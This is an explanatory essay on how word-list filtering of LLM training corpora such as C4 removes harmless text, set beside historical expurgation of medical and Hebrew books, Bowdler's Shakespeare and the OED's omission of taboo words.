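# What expurgated books, dictionaries and libraries reveal about word-list filtering of AI training data

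## What is a word-list filter, and who uses one?

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text usually comes from the web, and much of the web is spam, pornography or machine-made filler, so the people who build a corpus filter it first. A word-list filter is one of the methods that need the least computation. Someone compiles a fixed list of offensive terms (a word list, which many papers call a blocklist), and a program removes every page that contains any of them, whatever the word means in context.

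People removed material they found objectionable from texts long before computers. Editors expurgated books, cutting or altering the passages they judged offensive and keeping the rest in circulation. Dictionary makers left words out, and librarians took whole books off the shelf. Cutting of this kind tends to remove harmless or valuable material that nobody meant to remove, which is the collateral loss. Whether this history is a guide to word-list filtering depends largely on what the program matches and how much it discards when it finds a match.

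### From crawl to corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) puts the archive's output at about 20 terabytes of text a month. Most of this is not natural language but material such as menus, error messages and repeated paragraphs, so builders filter it in several steps. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, describes a typical process. Software extracts the text from each page's code, identifies the language, drops pages from unwanted web addresses, cleans up individual lines, tests whole documents for quality, removes personal information and deletes duplicates. These steps reduced 99 crawls to about 6.4 billion documents.

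*Olmo 3* (2025), on another open model, reports 252.6 billion documents at the start and 38.7 billion, or about 15%, after the first rounds of filtering. Most of the loss came from tests for things like length and repetition. The step that matched banned words, which checked only web addresses, removed roughly 1%. That is still about two and a half billion documents, and there is no reason to expect them to be a random 1% of the crawl.

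### One match and the page goes

The best-documented word-list filter belongs to C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Raffel and colleagues at Google built from an April 2019 web crawl to train a model called T5. Their rule removed "any page that contained any word" on a public list called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". A build script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, uses a fixed version of that list. If someone later takes a harmless word off the public list, a corpus built with the script will still lose every page that contains it.

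The matching itself takes a few lines of code. In a Dutch adaptation of the C4 cleaning code, also on Hugging Face, it runs as follows:

1. Convert the whole text of the page to lower case.
2. Search it for any entry on the list. An entry counts only if it stands alone, with a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on each side.
3. On the first match, stop and drop the page. If there is no match, go on to the other cleaning steps.

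*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives "sex" as one of the entries on the English list. A single occurrence of the word would therefore make the filter remove an entire 2,000-word page advising parents on sex education. The filter doesn't count occurrences or adjust for length, so it would treat that page the same way as a page of pornographic spam that repeats the word two hundred times.

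The order of the steps matters too. The Dutch code searches the page for listed words before it strips out menus and stray fragments. One listed word in a link at the foot of an article is enough for the code to discard the whole article, even if the next step would have removed that line.

C4 has other all-or-nothing rules. Raffel and colleagues also dropped every page containing a curly bracket, because programmers use curly brackets constantly and writers of ordinary prose almost never do. This is a crude but fairly reasonable test for computer code. The word list also assumes that a single token is enough to identify the kind of page it appears on, and that assumption is much less reliable for "sex" than for a curly bracket.

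### Scunthorpe

Step 2 above is whole-word matching. The alternative is substring matching, where an entry counts even inside a longer word. The standard example is the name of the English town of Scunthorpe, whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity, so a substring filter deletes it and a whole-word filter does not.

Some people choose substring matching deliberately. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes WordFilter, a small tool that Darius Kazemi wrote to stop automated Twitter accounts from posting slurs by accident. It deliberately matches too much so that it can catch run-together insults that no one thought to list. It therefore also catches "snigger", "homology" and "Scunthorpe", which is tolerable because the program can compose another tweet. Substring replacement, where the program swaps the offending letters for something milder, produces odder results.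 *Obscenity Filters*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, repeats an example from an old computer-club archive, in which a filter had changed "classic" so that the text said Apple had made a "clbuttic mistake".

Whole-word matching avoids these problems but has others. It treats a hyphen as a word boundary, so an entry for "sex" matches "same-sex marriage", though not "Sussex". An entry also covers only its exact spelling, so plurals and deliberate misspellings get through unless they are listed too. Hugging Face's *LDNOOBW V2*, an enlarged successor to the list behind C4, has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its notes attribute the length of the English part to people's ingenuity in getting around profanity filters. Whole-word matching also relies on spaces between words, which Chinese doesn't use. The character 幹, an obscenity in some contexts, also appears in ordinary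 words for working and for a tree trunk.

### Where the list came from

The C4 list comes from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, which used it to keep bad words out of the suggestions that appear as a customer types a search. It was not written to filter training data. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company says the choice is subjective and varies with culture and language. It calls the list a best guess and invites the public to add entries.

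The test is sensible for its first purpose. If the search box declines to suggest "sex", a customer who wants such pictures can finish typing the word, and nothing has disappeared from the library. A false alarm does almost no harm, so it makes sense to list anything doubtful. When the same list is used to filter a corpus, each false alarm removes a whole page, but the entries were chosen when errors hardly mattered. A good part of the collateral loss probably starts with the decision to reuse the list.

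The list is also uneven across languages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) counts 403 entries for English, 168 for Italian, 66 for German and 14 for Filipino. Esperanto, which has hardly any native speakers, has 37. The full set covers 28 languages, including Klingon. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), mC4, the multilingual version of C4, deletes documents using the same list. The same rule must therefore filter English much more heavily than Filipino, because more volunteers had entered English words.

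In July 2022, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators for *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, which helps explain why Google engineers borrowed a public word list. According to the creator, the team had nine engineers and no one responsible for the dataset. They were reluctant to decide what counted as good web content, and Google would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. Using a public list left the definition to its makers. The creator called it "the best bad option" and said that the loss of text about and by marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection three years later, but it is consistent with the C4 paper, which describes the rule in a single sentence.

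### What spelling cannot settle

Since the filter matches spelling alone, it runs together several things that readers keep apart without effort.

Using a word is different from mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses the word, while a dictionary that defines it or a newspaper that quotes it from a trial only mentions it. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *Toxicity of the Commons* that a text in training data can discuss an offensive term without being offensive.

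A word-list filter also has no information about who is speaking. This matters for reclaimed slurs, which are insulting words that members of the insulted group use among themselves in a neutral or friendly sense. Dodge and colleagues cite research on one such word on the list, which people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Without information about the speaker, the filter can also remove a disproportionate share of text in some varieties of a language, such as African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak.

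Anyone who measures such effects has to say whether they mean text by members of a group, such as a memoir by a lesbian writer, or text about the group, such as a newspaper report on a marriage law. Studies generally measure one or the other, and a filter could in principle remove most of one while leaving the other intact.

Word-list filters differ in how much they cut. Expurgation in the strict sense removes the words and keeps the work, whereas C4's rule removes the whole page. At least one corpus has been expurgated in the strict sense. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) introduced PG-19, a collection of books from Project Gutenberg, the free library of mostly out-of-copyright texts. PG-19's builders took a list of discriminatory words from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, and replaced each occurrence with a placeholder. Thomas Bowdler did something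 similar when he published a family Shakespeare with the indecent lines cut.

### The other filters

Developers rarely use word lists alone. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) sorted the filtering methods in 55 technical reports into eight types, four of which appear often.

| Filter | What the program checks | A typical mistake | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Whether listed words occur in the page's text | Deletes a health page, passes abuse in polite words | C4, mC4 |
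| Web-address list | Whether the site is on a list, or its address contains a listed word | Misses offensive text on ordinary sites | Falcon, Olmo 3 |
| Toxicity classifier | A trained model's score for how offensive the text is | Reacts to harmless words: one that Arnett and colleagues tested was over-sensitive to "army" | Dolma, Apertus |
| Quality filter | How closely the text resembles a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia | Drops good writing in an unfamiliar style | GPT-3, Gopher |

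The four kinds of filter overlap. An address filter often contains a word list, and a developer may run all four in sequence. A later filter can easily remove a page that an earlier one kept, so the absence of some kind of text from a finished corpus does not by itself show that the word list removed it.

### Who uses word lists now

Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2021 against using blocklists to build corpora from the web. Developers have since taken different approaches. Accounts of these approaches rely heavily on developers who publish their methods, and most of the big commercial ones do not. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering for pretraining data in the reports on GPT-4, Claude or DeepSeek-V3, so those companies may use word lists or may have abandoned them.

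Some open projects still delete every document that contains a listed word. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose builders applied C4 filtering to part of their web text, which included removing documents with toxic words. *Fietje* (2024), on a small Dutch model, prints its own list and excludes any document that contains an entry. The paper acknowledges that the list is strict and includes ambiguous words such as "zak", which is a vulgar insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. The list also includes "pleuritis", because the Dutch swear with diseases, so the filter would remove a page about an inflamed lung lining. The paper justifies this strictness on the grounds that Fietje began from an existing model and needed only a limited amount of additional clean Dutch text. It promises a more refined method for later versions.

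Others have kept the list but softened the rule. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) used the Shutterstock list in both languages to filter text for ELMOD, a German and English model, but they removed a text only when listed words made up more than 0.005 of it, or one word in 200. They chose a ratio specifically to avoid losing documents with an isolated profanity. A 2,000-word page can contain ten listed words and be kept, but a single match still removes any text under 200 words. In the web corpus behind K2-V2, a quarter of the documents have 156 words or fewer. If German pages are similar, C4's rule still effectively applies to a sizeable minority of them.

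A third group looks for listed words in a page's address instead of its text. Olmo 3 does this with lists from two earlier corpora. *FLUX* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, with three lists of differing strictness. A word on the first list counts only if it stands alone in the address, between hyphens or full stops. A word on the second counts even inside another word, so an address containing "Scunthorpe" could again be rejected. Words on the third are weaker evidence, so the program rejects a page only after two matches. *FLUX* reports that the first list removed 343 documents, about 0.01% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read), while a ready-made list of banned sites removed 12,057. An address filter spares an article that quotes a slur in its text, as long as the slur isn't in the headline, which often becomes part of the address.

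Some projects use a trained model to find harmful text. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report that the builders of Apertus, a Swiss open model, ran toxicity classifiers in nine languages and left text in low-resource languages as it was. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter for harmful and adult web text that uses a score from a language model. These methods differ from word lists and make errors of their own, but a classifier trained on examples of abuse may well have learned to react to much the same words.

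Finally, some corpora count the matches but don't delete documents because of them. One is FineWeb2, which covers more than a thousand languages and records each document's number of profanity-list matches in its metadata. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited its 26.5 million Slovak documents. They found three overlapping sets of pornographic spam that had passed the corpus's filters, and every document in them had at least three matches. In blind samples, a native speaker judged between 83% and 100% of the labelled documents to be defective. This is decent evidence that repeated matches, together with other signals, can point to real junk, but it doesn't show how many harmless Slovak pages also have three matches.

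*Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a blocklist to keep hazardous knowledge out of models, a different target from Shutterstock's, and tests it with and without a classifier that rechecks the flagged documents. For the last stage of pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%, sparing nearly half of what the list would have deleted.

Pages that one team only flags may later be deleted by another, though. The notes to *LDNOOBW V2* recommend treating word lists as one quality signal among several, and they name RedPajama, a large open web corpus, as the example to follow. The Lucie team drew on two web corpora and applied C4 filtering to one of them, RedPajama, using its signals to delete pages.

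## What did expurgated editions cut, and what else was lost?

In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued Rome's first Index of Prohibited Books, a list of books that Catholics could no longer own or read. It banned more than 500 authors, including Leonhart Fuchs, a German Protestant who was among the best botanists and physicians of the century. His books were not about religion, and Catholic doctors relied on them. Within months both readers and Church officials saw that the ban was a problem for medicine. They settled on expurgation, and a doctor with permission could keep a book by Fuchs if he removed Fuchs's name from it.

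### Doctors with the wrong religion

According to *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020), a history of medical censorship in Italy, the early indexes banned Protestants' books on any subject, and also books that Protestants had only edited. Protestant scholars in northern Europe had prepared many of the best new editions and translations of the ancient medical writers, so Catholic physicians lost lawful access to those too. They also lost the best illustrated guides to medicinal plants, and the seven hundred case histories of Amatus Lusitanus, a Portuguese physician and secret Jew who had expressed doubts about clerical celibacy.

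In *Forbidden knowledge*, a review of the book of the same title, Martin (2021) observes that medical writing contained relatively little that the censors saw as unorthodox, with a few notable exceptions. Most of what doctors lost was therefore material the censors had no objection to, and expurgation was an attempt to recover it.

Inquisitors and lay scholars did some of the cutting, and the books' owners did a good deal. At first they had no agreed list of what to remove. Church officials tried to get one from scholars at Padua, home to many of Italy's leading physicians, but owners would not hand over their books and few of the scholars finished the tedious job of marking passages. A printed list of official cuts, the *Index Expurgatorius*, appeared in 1607. According to *Review of Forbidden knowledge* (Davies, 2021), making these cuts in one's own books became a standard condition of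 a licence to read prohibited works. The list was far from complete. It included some of the cuts marked by Girolamo Rossi, an unusually devoted expurgator and physician in Ravenna, but many others remained in his papers.

Martin lists cuts to passages on magic, astrology, divination and sexual topics, and to attacks on the clergy or on Catholic "superstition". But censors spent much of their effort striking out names: those of Protestant authors, of translators such as Janus Cornarius and even of printers such as Johannes Oporinus.

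Paschal Le Coq's medical bibliography of 1590 credited Fuchs with writing many things "in a useful fashion" about herbal remedies. In a copy now in Madrid, a censor following the Spanish Index of 1612 crossed out the Latin word for "usefully" and left the rest of the sentence alone. Marcus explains that usefulness had by then become a mark of piety, and the theologians behind the Spanish Index did not think a Protestant like Fuchs could have it. The deletion did not affect the botany in Fuchs's own books, but it removed the bibliography's judgment that his writing was useful.

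These methods hid Fuchs's name poorly. Marcus, in *Censoring Leonhart Fuchs*, describes copies now in the library of the New York Academy of Medicine. In one, someone hastily brushed ink over the name, probably an official with many books to get through. In another, a later reader washed the ink off. On the title page of a 1604 edition, a thin line runs through enormous letters that are still legible. One owner altered LEONHART FUCHS into a row of nonsense characters. Other censors pasted blank paper over the name, and later owners often wrote it back in on the paper.

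Davies reports Marcus's view that the Church valued crossing out the names as a way to mark who belonged to the Catholic community and who did not, and that it never really expected readers to forget the names.

So the medical knowledge survived, at least for readers with a licence. In 1670 the physician Francesco Redi joked to a Medici patron that prohibited books would cost him his soul, though he held a licence from the Roman Inquisition to keep many of them. Such licences went mostly to the powerful and to professionals in good standing. Other readers were still banned from reading any part of a prohibited book. The Marciana library in Venice catalogued its prohibited books in a disordered group called "diversi", so that nobody would come across them by accident.

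### Hebrew books

The damage to Hebrew books was worse and lasted much longer. The authorities in Rome burned the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, in September 1553. In 1564 a new papal index allowed it again if printers removed insults to Christianity and left out the word "Talmud".

The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Hebrew Books*, an article from the early 1900s, describes how the Inquisition censored books already in Jewish homes. It demanded the books from their owners and passed them to revisers, most of them poor converts from Judaism. The revisers, whose fees the owners paid, destroyed the forbidden works, inked out objectionable words and passages in the rest, and returned those with a signed certificate.

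What counted as objectionable? The Jewish Virtual Library's *Censorship*, an encyclopaedia entry, mentions expressions such as "Talmud" and "goi" (also spelled "goy", a gentile), which censors deleted, altered or tore out. That sounds very like a word list. The written rules are more mixed. Gerosolomitano, in *Sefer ha-zikuk (The Book of Expurgation)*, a manual that this convert and reviser completed at Mantua in 1596, lays down twenty of them, including these:

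| What the censor finds | What he should do | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "Heretic" or "heretics" | Erase it | The word alone |
| Priests, bishops, dukes or popes | Erase the mention, unless the person clearly lived before Christ | The word and the date |
| "Gentile" | Replace it if the context disgraces the gentile, but leave it in an ordinary law about food or the Sabbath | The word and its context |
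| God grieving over the loss of Israel | Erase the passage | The idea, in whatever words |

The usual replacement was "akum", an abbreviation of the Hebrew for "worshipers of stars and constellations". It turned a remark about the neighbours into one about pagans who had vanished long ago. Only the table's rule about heretics works exactly as a modern word list does. The manual ends with a warning that "much study is required".

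The revisers had little time to study each book. In a note probably written in 1612, Gerosolomitano counted 29,011 printed books and manuscripts that he had revised. If he started in 1578, the earliest date for him in the encyclopedia's list of censors, he averaged more than two a day, every day, for 34 years, so he can't have read them all closely. Revisers often worked from a list of known passages, or corrected one copy and used it as a pattern for the others.

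The results were often poor. Zilberberg, in *Woe Is Unto Whom?*, an essay on a censored passage of the Talmud, says that some censors swapped "buzzwords" such as "goy" with no regard to context. The Jewish Encyclopedia collects mistakes that it regards as genuine, having discarded some popular ones as invented:

- In 1575 Laurentius Franguellus struck "talmud" out of a prayer in which it was the ordinary Hebrew word for knowledge.
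- In 1602 Luigi of Bologna took a passage about cutting hair for a reference to a cleric. He also deleted the start of a remark about a man who bathes while holding an insect, because he thought it was about baptism.
- Several censors struck two names, Mashiah and Jeshua, from the preface to a Bible commentary by Abraham ibn Ezra. They evidently thought that these meant the Messiah and Jesus. Ibn Ezra was referring to two earlier commentators.

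A program that searched for those names, or for "talmud", would have made the same deletions. The bathing man is a different sort of error, because someone had to imagine a reference to baptism.

In 1624 Ciro Yaghel reported on a batch of Hebrew books for an inquisitor in Modena. *Jews Under Surveillance* (Francesconi, 2009) presents his report in translation. Yaghel complained that inexpert correctors had struck out things that had nothing to do with Christians, and that newly printed prayer books had copied the mistakes. He pointed out that Jewish writers sometimes use "goy" for their own nation. He thought that when a passage does give offence, the cause is usually its subject and not the word. He also argued that careless cutting insulted the Church, because striking out a passage against sorcerers or fire-worshippers implies that it describes Christians and may suggest the idea to readers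 who had never thought of it.

Much of the text lost from individual copies could be recovered. Some of the censors' ink faded until the words showed through again, although in other books the acid in it ate the paper. Owners restored passages with chemicals or wrote them in the margin, at the risk of heavy fines and prison. From the late sixteenth century onwards, revisers sometimes tore out pages with too many offending passages, so most Italian copies of the early editions of Joseph Albo's *Ikkarim* lack several leaves. But the censors were very inconsistent. One might score a book heavily while another hardly touched his copy, and a bribe could buy a certificate for a book that no one had expurgated at all. This inconsistency protected the literature, because a passage missing from one copy could survive in another.

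Print removed that protection, because a change made once at the press went into every copy. No printer used the permission of 1564 until 1578, when one in Basel took the risk. His edition left out a whole tractate, *Avodah Zarah*, which deals with Jews' relations with idol-worshippers. Talmudology, a blog that follows the daily cycle of Talmud study, quotes the historian Marvin Heller's opinion that the tractate's name was enough to disqualify it.

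Other changes in the Basel edition are much harder to see. In the tractate *Berakhot*, God sits through the night and mourns: "Woe is me, for I destroyed my Temple". The censored version replaces his grief with blame, and reads "Woe to the children, because of whose sins I destroyed my Temple". Zilberberg thinks the censors changed it because Christianity taught that God had replaced the Jews with a new people, and this teaching did not allow for God to regret what he had done. The guess is plausible and fits the rule about God's grief in the 1596 manual, but the censors left no explanation, and they left a similar passage elsewhere in the Talmud unchanged.

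Later printers dropped most of the explanatory notes that the Basel censors had added, one of which taught the Christian doctrine of original sin, because they were obviously not part of the Talmud. The altered wording stayed. It was difficult to spot, since it left no gap or ink blot, and a printer who restored the older text risked trouble with the censors of his own day. The Vilna edition of the 1880s, which became the standard one, therefore has the censor's wording about the children and their sins. So does ArtScroll's Schottenstein edition, a modern English translation, which adds a note drawing a religious lesson from it. The same edition explains a rule against doing business on Sundays as a rule about sun-worshipping Babylonian pagans. Talmudology shows that a fourteenth-century manuscript in Paris has the word "Christian" in that passage.

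Restoring the text has taken a long time. Winners Auctions, in a sale listing, describes a booklet of omitted passages printed in Königsberg in 1861. The compiler left out the place and date and only hinted that his name was Asher. Nothing else is known of him. In the same century, Raphael Rabbinovicz found a fourteenth-century Talmud in a government library in Munich. Hadran, a Talmud-study organisation, says it contained passages that other manuscripts lacked. Some of the evidence for the text would have been lost if that volume had burned.

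The recovery of censored text is still uneven. The Seforim Blog's *ArtScroll and More* (2015) found that ArtScroll told its readers about one deletion from the Vilna text but not another. In *Uncensored* (2021), Ben Johanan notes that most editions of the medieval jurist Maimonides now include the passages in which he classes Christianity as idolatry. She also argues that contemporary Orthodox scholars' work of "uncensoring" is closely linked to open animosity towards Christianity. Some of what the censors removed really was hostile, so not every cut was an accident.

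### For the use of the Dauphin

The Delphin editions were a series of Latin classics that French scholars prepared in the seventeenth century for the Dauphin, the heir of Louis XIV. The editors censored some of the texts, and *ad usum Delphini* ("for the use of the Dauphin") became another term for expurgation. The cuts did little lasting harm because scholars all over Europe owned other editions of the same authors, where they could still read the missing passages.

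### The Bowdlers

The verb "bowdlerise" comes from Thomas Bowdler's name, but his sister Henrietta, known as Harriet, did most of the work on the first *Family Shakespeare*. It came out in 1807 without an editor's name, probably because a respectable woman could not admit in public that she understood the lines she had taken out. It contained 20 plays and left out about 10% of the text. Thomas took over for the 1818 second edition, which had 36 plays in ten volumes.

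As children, the two had listened to their father read Shakespeare aloud, and they only later realised that he had been skipping parts. They wanted to do the same for families whose fathers were less able to make cuts as they read.

They had no list of words. The 1818 title page promised to omit whatever "cannot with propriety be read in a family" and to add nothing to the original. Thomas kept the first promise better than the second, because he often softened a line where he could have dropped it:

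| Play | Shakespeare | *The Family Shakespeare* |
|---|---|---|
| *Othello* | "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs" | "Your daughter and the Moor are now together" |
| *Romeo and Juliet* | "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon" | "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon" |

The *Romeo and Juliet* line loses a dirty joke, but it still gives the time of day. The change to *Othello* loses more. Iago is shouting up at a father's window in the middle of the night, and he picks the crudest image he can think of because he wants to enrage the man. With "together", the father still learns the news, but the line loses its malice. Bowdler also cut an earlier line in the same scene about an "old black ram", where Iago's racial contempt is plainest. Bowdler's readers therefore met a politer villain and may not have understood why the other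 characters were so upset.

Bowdler similarly cut some of the allusions to rape from *Titus Andronicus* but kept the rape itself, which is essential to the plot. In his version, the villain Aaron tells the two brothers to "revel with Lavinia" instead of "serve your lust", which makes the rape sound almost like merrymaking.

Bowdler had the most trouble with plays whose plots depend on sex. In *Measure for Measure*, a judge offers to spare a man's life if the man's sister will sleep with the judge. Bowdler complained that the indecent expressions were "so interwoven with the story" that he could hardly separate the two. In 1818 he gave up and reprinted a stage version prepared by the actor John Philip Kemble. His own attempt appeared in 1820.

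He admitted that taking the adultery out of *Othello* would destroy the tragedy. He trimmed what he could, decided that the play was a useful warning, and advised any family that still objected to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet". Guillermo Sánchez, who censored a copy of the 1632 Second Folio (an early collected edition of Shakespeare) for the Spanish Inquisition, dealt with the same difficulty in *Measure for Measure* by cutting out the whole play.

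Booksellers went on selling Shakespeare's original text, which was never in danger of being lost, and anyone can compare it with Bowdler's version. Thomas and Stephen Bulfinch changed Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!" in an 1865 edition. Critics have blamed Bowdler for this change, but comparing the texts has cleared him. A collection of old books can contain any of these versions, which matters if someone later uses it as training text.

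### Reading and matching

Bowdler read every passage he cut and could judge a line in the context of its scene. His mistakes were mostly of taste. A censor who inked out "Fuchs" needed only to recognise the name. In this respect the Catholic and Hebrew censors were closer to the word list used to filter C4, though neither group went by words alone. The 1559 ban on authors is an even closer match to a list of blocked web addresses, because it rejected books for their source, whatever they contained.

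An expurgatory index lists the passages to cut from a book, which puts it somewhere between judgment and matching. One person read the book and decided what to cut, and after that anyone with the list could repeat the cuts without understanding them. During a large round of book searches in the Papal States in 1753 and 1754, the censor corrected a single copy of each title and made the owners transfer his cuts to all the others. This method saves a lot of reading, but it also reproduces every mistake, as Yaghel had already found with his prayer books.

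Judgment is not obviously better than a strict word rule. Editors who rely on it tend to go beyond removing indecency or heresy. Harriet Bowdler cut decent scenes because she found them trivial or uninteresting, and her brother had to put them back. Juan Caramuel, a seventeenth-century Spanish censor, told his colleagues to correct authors' grammar and mathematics as well as their errors of faith. Judgment is also erratic. The writer Richard Whiteing went through Bowdler's edition in 1916 and found it so inconsistent that he compared the editor to a baby with a pair of shears. Readers can at least work out afterwards what a strict word rule must have removed, which they can't do when the cuts depended on an editor's taste.

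The biggest difficulty with expurgation is the time it takes. The Bowdlers had 36 plays to expurgate, and Gerosolomitano had 29,011 works. Anyone with that many texts will probably end up using a method that needs less reading, even if, like Gerosolomitano, they have written a manual that calls for more.

### Was a cut text better than none?

Expurgators have usually defended their editions by arguing that readers who couldn't have had the full text at least got most of it.

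This is most convincing where the books would otherwise have been banned or burned. Marcus credits expurgation with saving Fuchs's books from being burned by the inquisitors. Raz-Krakotzkin, in *The Censor, the Editor, and the Text*, argues more broadly that the censorship of Hebrew books gave Jews explicit permission to print and use most of their literature. He points out that Jewish publishing flourished in the decades when the system took shape. The *Shulhan Arukh*, which became the standard code of Jewish law, first appeared in 1565. He does not say that censorship caused the revival, and he calls every encounter with a censor violent, but he rejects the idea that Jewish culture was in decline.

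A Jewish owner in Mantua would naturally reply that the defence that expurgation saved books is weaker than it looks, because the Church had created the danger he was paying to remove. Saving books is a reasonable excuse for a particular censor, who might have been the most lenient one available, but a poor excuse for the system that employed him.

Not everyone under threat agreed that a damaged text was better than none. *The Doctored Talmud*, a recorded class by Dinerman, describes a drastically censored edition of *Berakhot* that appeared in Prague in 1728 and set off a fierce debate among Jews over whether to print such a text at all. The Basel text suggests one good reason to refuse. Later readers studied its altered lines as the real text, with no idea that anything had changed.

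Nobody had banned Shakespeare, so the case for the Bowdlers' edition depends instead on whether some children would otherwise have gone without his plays. The first edition attracted little attention. Sales of the second rose sharply after two literary magazines quarrelled over it in 1821 and 1822, and by 1900 there were almost 50 rival expurgated Shakespeares. The poet Swinburne, who was no prude, wrote in 1894 that no man had done Shakespeare better service than Bowdler.

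All this shows that parents wanted such books, but not what they would have bought if there had been none. The Bowdlers' own childhood suggests that some families could do without them, since their father read Shakespeare to them from an ordinary copy and skipped the unsuitable passages as he went. Some girls in strict households probably read the *Family Shakespeare* and would have read no other edition, though nobody counted how many.

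Still, readers of the *Family Shakespeare*, unlike those of the Basel *Berakhot*, could see from the title page that the text was cut, and could buy an uncut edition if they wanted one.

### Roald Dahl

In 2023 Puffin Books published new versions of Roald Dahl's children's books, without language that it considered inappropriate. It had hired sensitivity readers, who check a text for wording that may offend, so that the books could "continue to be enjoyed by all today". The James Bond novels went through the same treatment. The editors used their judgment to decide what to cut, much as Bowdler did, and for much the same reason. But Dahl's books are still in copyright, so his publisher and the owners of his rights decide which text goes on sale, whereas any printer in 1818 could publish an uncut Shakespeare. Readers can still find the older wording in earlier printings, which many homes and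 libraries have.

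## What happens when a dictionary omits offensive words?

The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), a historical dictionary of English, added entries for "fuck" and "cunt" in October 1972. Its first edition, published in parts from 1884 to 1928, and a 1933 supplement had omitted both words. English speakers kept using them anyway. But with no entries to explain the words, anyone who wanted to know how old or how offensive they were had to look elsewhere for decades.

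### How Oxford left them out

The original plan for the OED allowed no omissions. In 1857 Richard Chenevix Trench told the Philological Society in London that the ideal dictionary should include every word in the literature of its language. Murray Scriptorium's *Defining obscenity*, an account based on the letters of the OED's chief editor, James Murray, notes that Parliament passed Britain's first Obscene Publications Act in the same year. The Act banned the public exposure of indecent texts, and publishers grew cautious.

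Private printing was one way round the law. John Stephen Farmer chose it for a scholarly dictionary of slang that included both words, but his printers refused to set the words in type. He sued the printers for breach of contract in 1891 and lost, because the court decided that nobody had to print an obscene book.

Murray also received conflicting advice. In 1890 four Oxford academics gave their opinions on "cock" and "cunt". Three wanted to include both, though one would allow only a single quotation for each. The fourth, Ingram Bywater, was "rather against" including "cock" and "strongly in favour" of including "cunt". Farmer thought "bugger" far more obscene than either. In the end Murray and his co-editors printed "bugger" and "cock" and left out "cunt", "fuck" and "condom".

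"Condom" looks out of place in that list, since it was never a swear word. The linguist Allen Walker Read later distinguished a taboo of word, where people may discuss the subject but not with that term, from a taboo of concept, where the subject itself is unacceptable and so is any word for it. James Dixon, one of Murray's advisers, was willing to see a short definition of "cunt" because he didn't consider the body part obscene, but he thought "condom" would be "too utterly obscene for the Dictionary" because it concerned contraception. The two taboos call for different treatment, but a list of spellings doesn't show which one applies to a word. A filter with "condom" on its list will also remove a clinic's leaflet that uses the word.

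Some readers complained at once. In 1893 the *National Observer* regretted that the dictionary lacked the "bad words". Its editor admitted to Murray that the newspaper had not dared to print the one it had in mind. J. Hamilton, who used the dictionary, wrote in 1899 that vulgar use of a word "does not ban it from the English language".

The law can't fully explain the omissions, because Oxford's own smaller dictionary was more permissive in some ways. Uchida (2019), in *The Treatment of Vulgar Words in Major English Dictionaries (3)*, notes that the *Concise Oxford Dictionary* of 1911 printed "shit", "piss" and "fart" with warnings such as "not in decent use". Its editors said they admitted vulgar words freely and only attached a caution. The big American dictionary of the same period, *Webster's New International* of 1909, left these words out.

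The OED's editors also left out some senses of words they included. Uchida's examples are the figurative senses of "bitch" and "prick". According to Examining the OED's *Sex and gender (initial notes & references)*, the 1933 supplement added "homosexual" but not the sexual sense of "lesbian". A reader who looked up "lesbian" after seeing it in a 1930s novel would have found only the sense relating to the Greek island of Lesbos.

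### What scholars did without

An OED entry lists dated quotations, starting with the earliest its editors can find, so a reader can follow a word's meaning and standing over time. Murray already had some of this evidence for the missing words, and he let Farmer borrow examples of "naughty words" from the dictionary's collection of quotations. The public and most scholars had no access to that collection.

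Even scholars who studied offensive words had to work around the taboo on printing them. In 1934 Allen Walker Read published "An Obscenity Symbol", a long essay on "fuck" that never printed the word. He used phrases such as "our word" instead, as The American Scholar's *Philip Gove and “Our Word”* recounts. Read had also copied down taboo language from the walls of public lavatories, which gave him evidence of how ordinary people used such words that respectable books of the time could hardly supply. But *Lexical Evidence*, his study of this writing, carried a notice restricting it to students of linguistics, folklore, abnormal psychology and related social sciences. The Lilly Library (2024) says that the book became even more famous for being unavailable than for its subject.

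Robert Burchfield, a medievalist from New Zealand, took charge of a new OED supplement in 1957. He was supposed to produce one volume in seven years but produced four in 29. Examining the OED's *Second Supplement (1972-86)* describes him as determined to rid the dictionary of "Victorian prudishness" and proud to be its first editor to include the two words. "We did not hold back," he told Time, whose article *Gazoomphing Gyver* described the long-publicised decision as one of the greatest cultural anticlimaxes of modern times.

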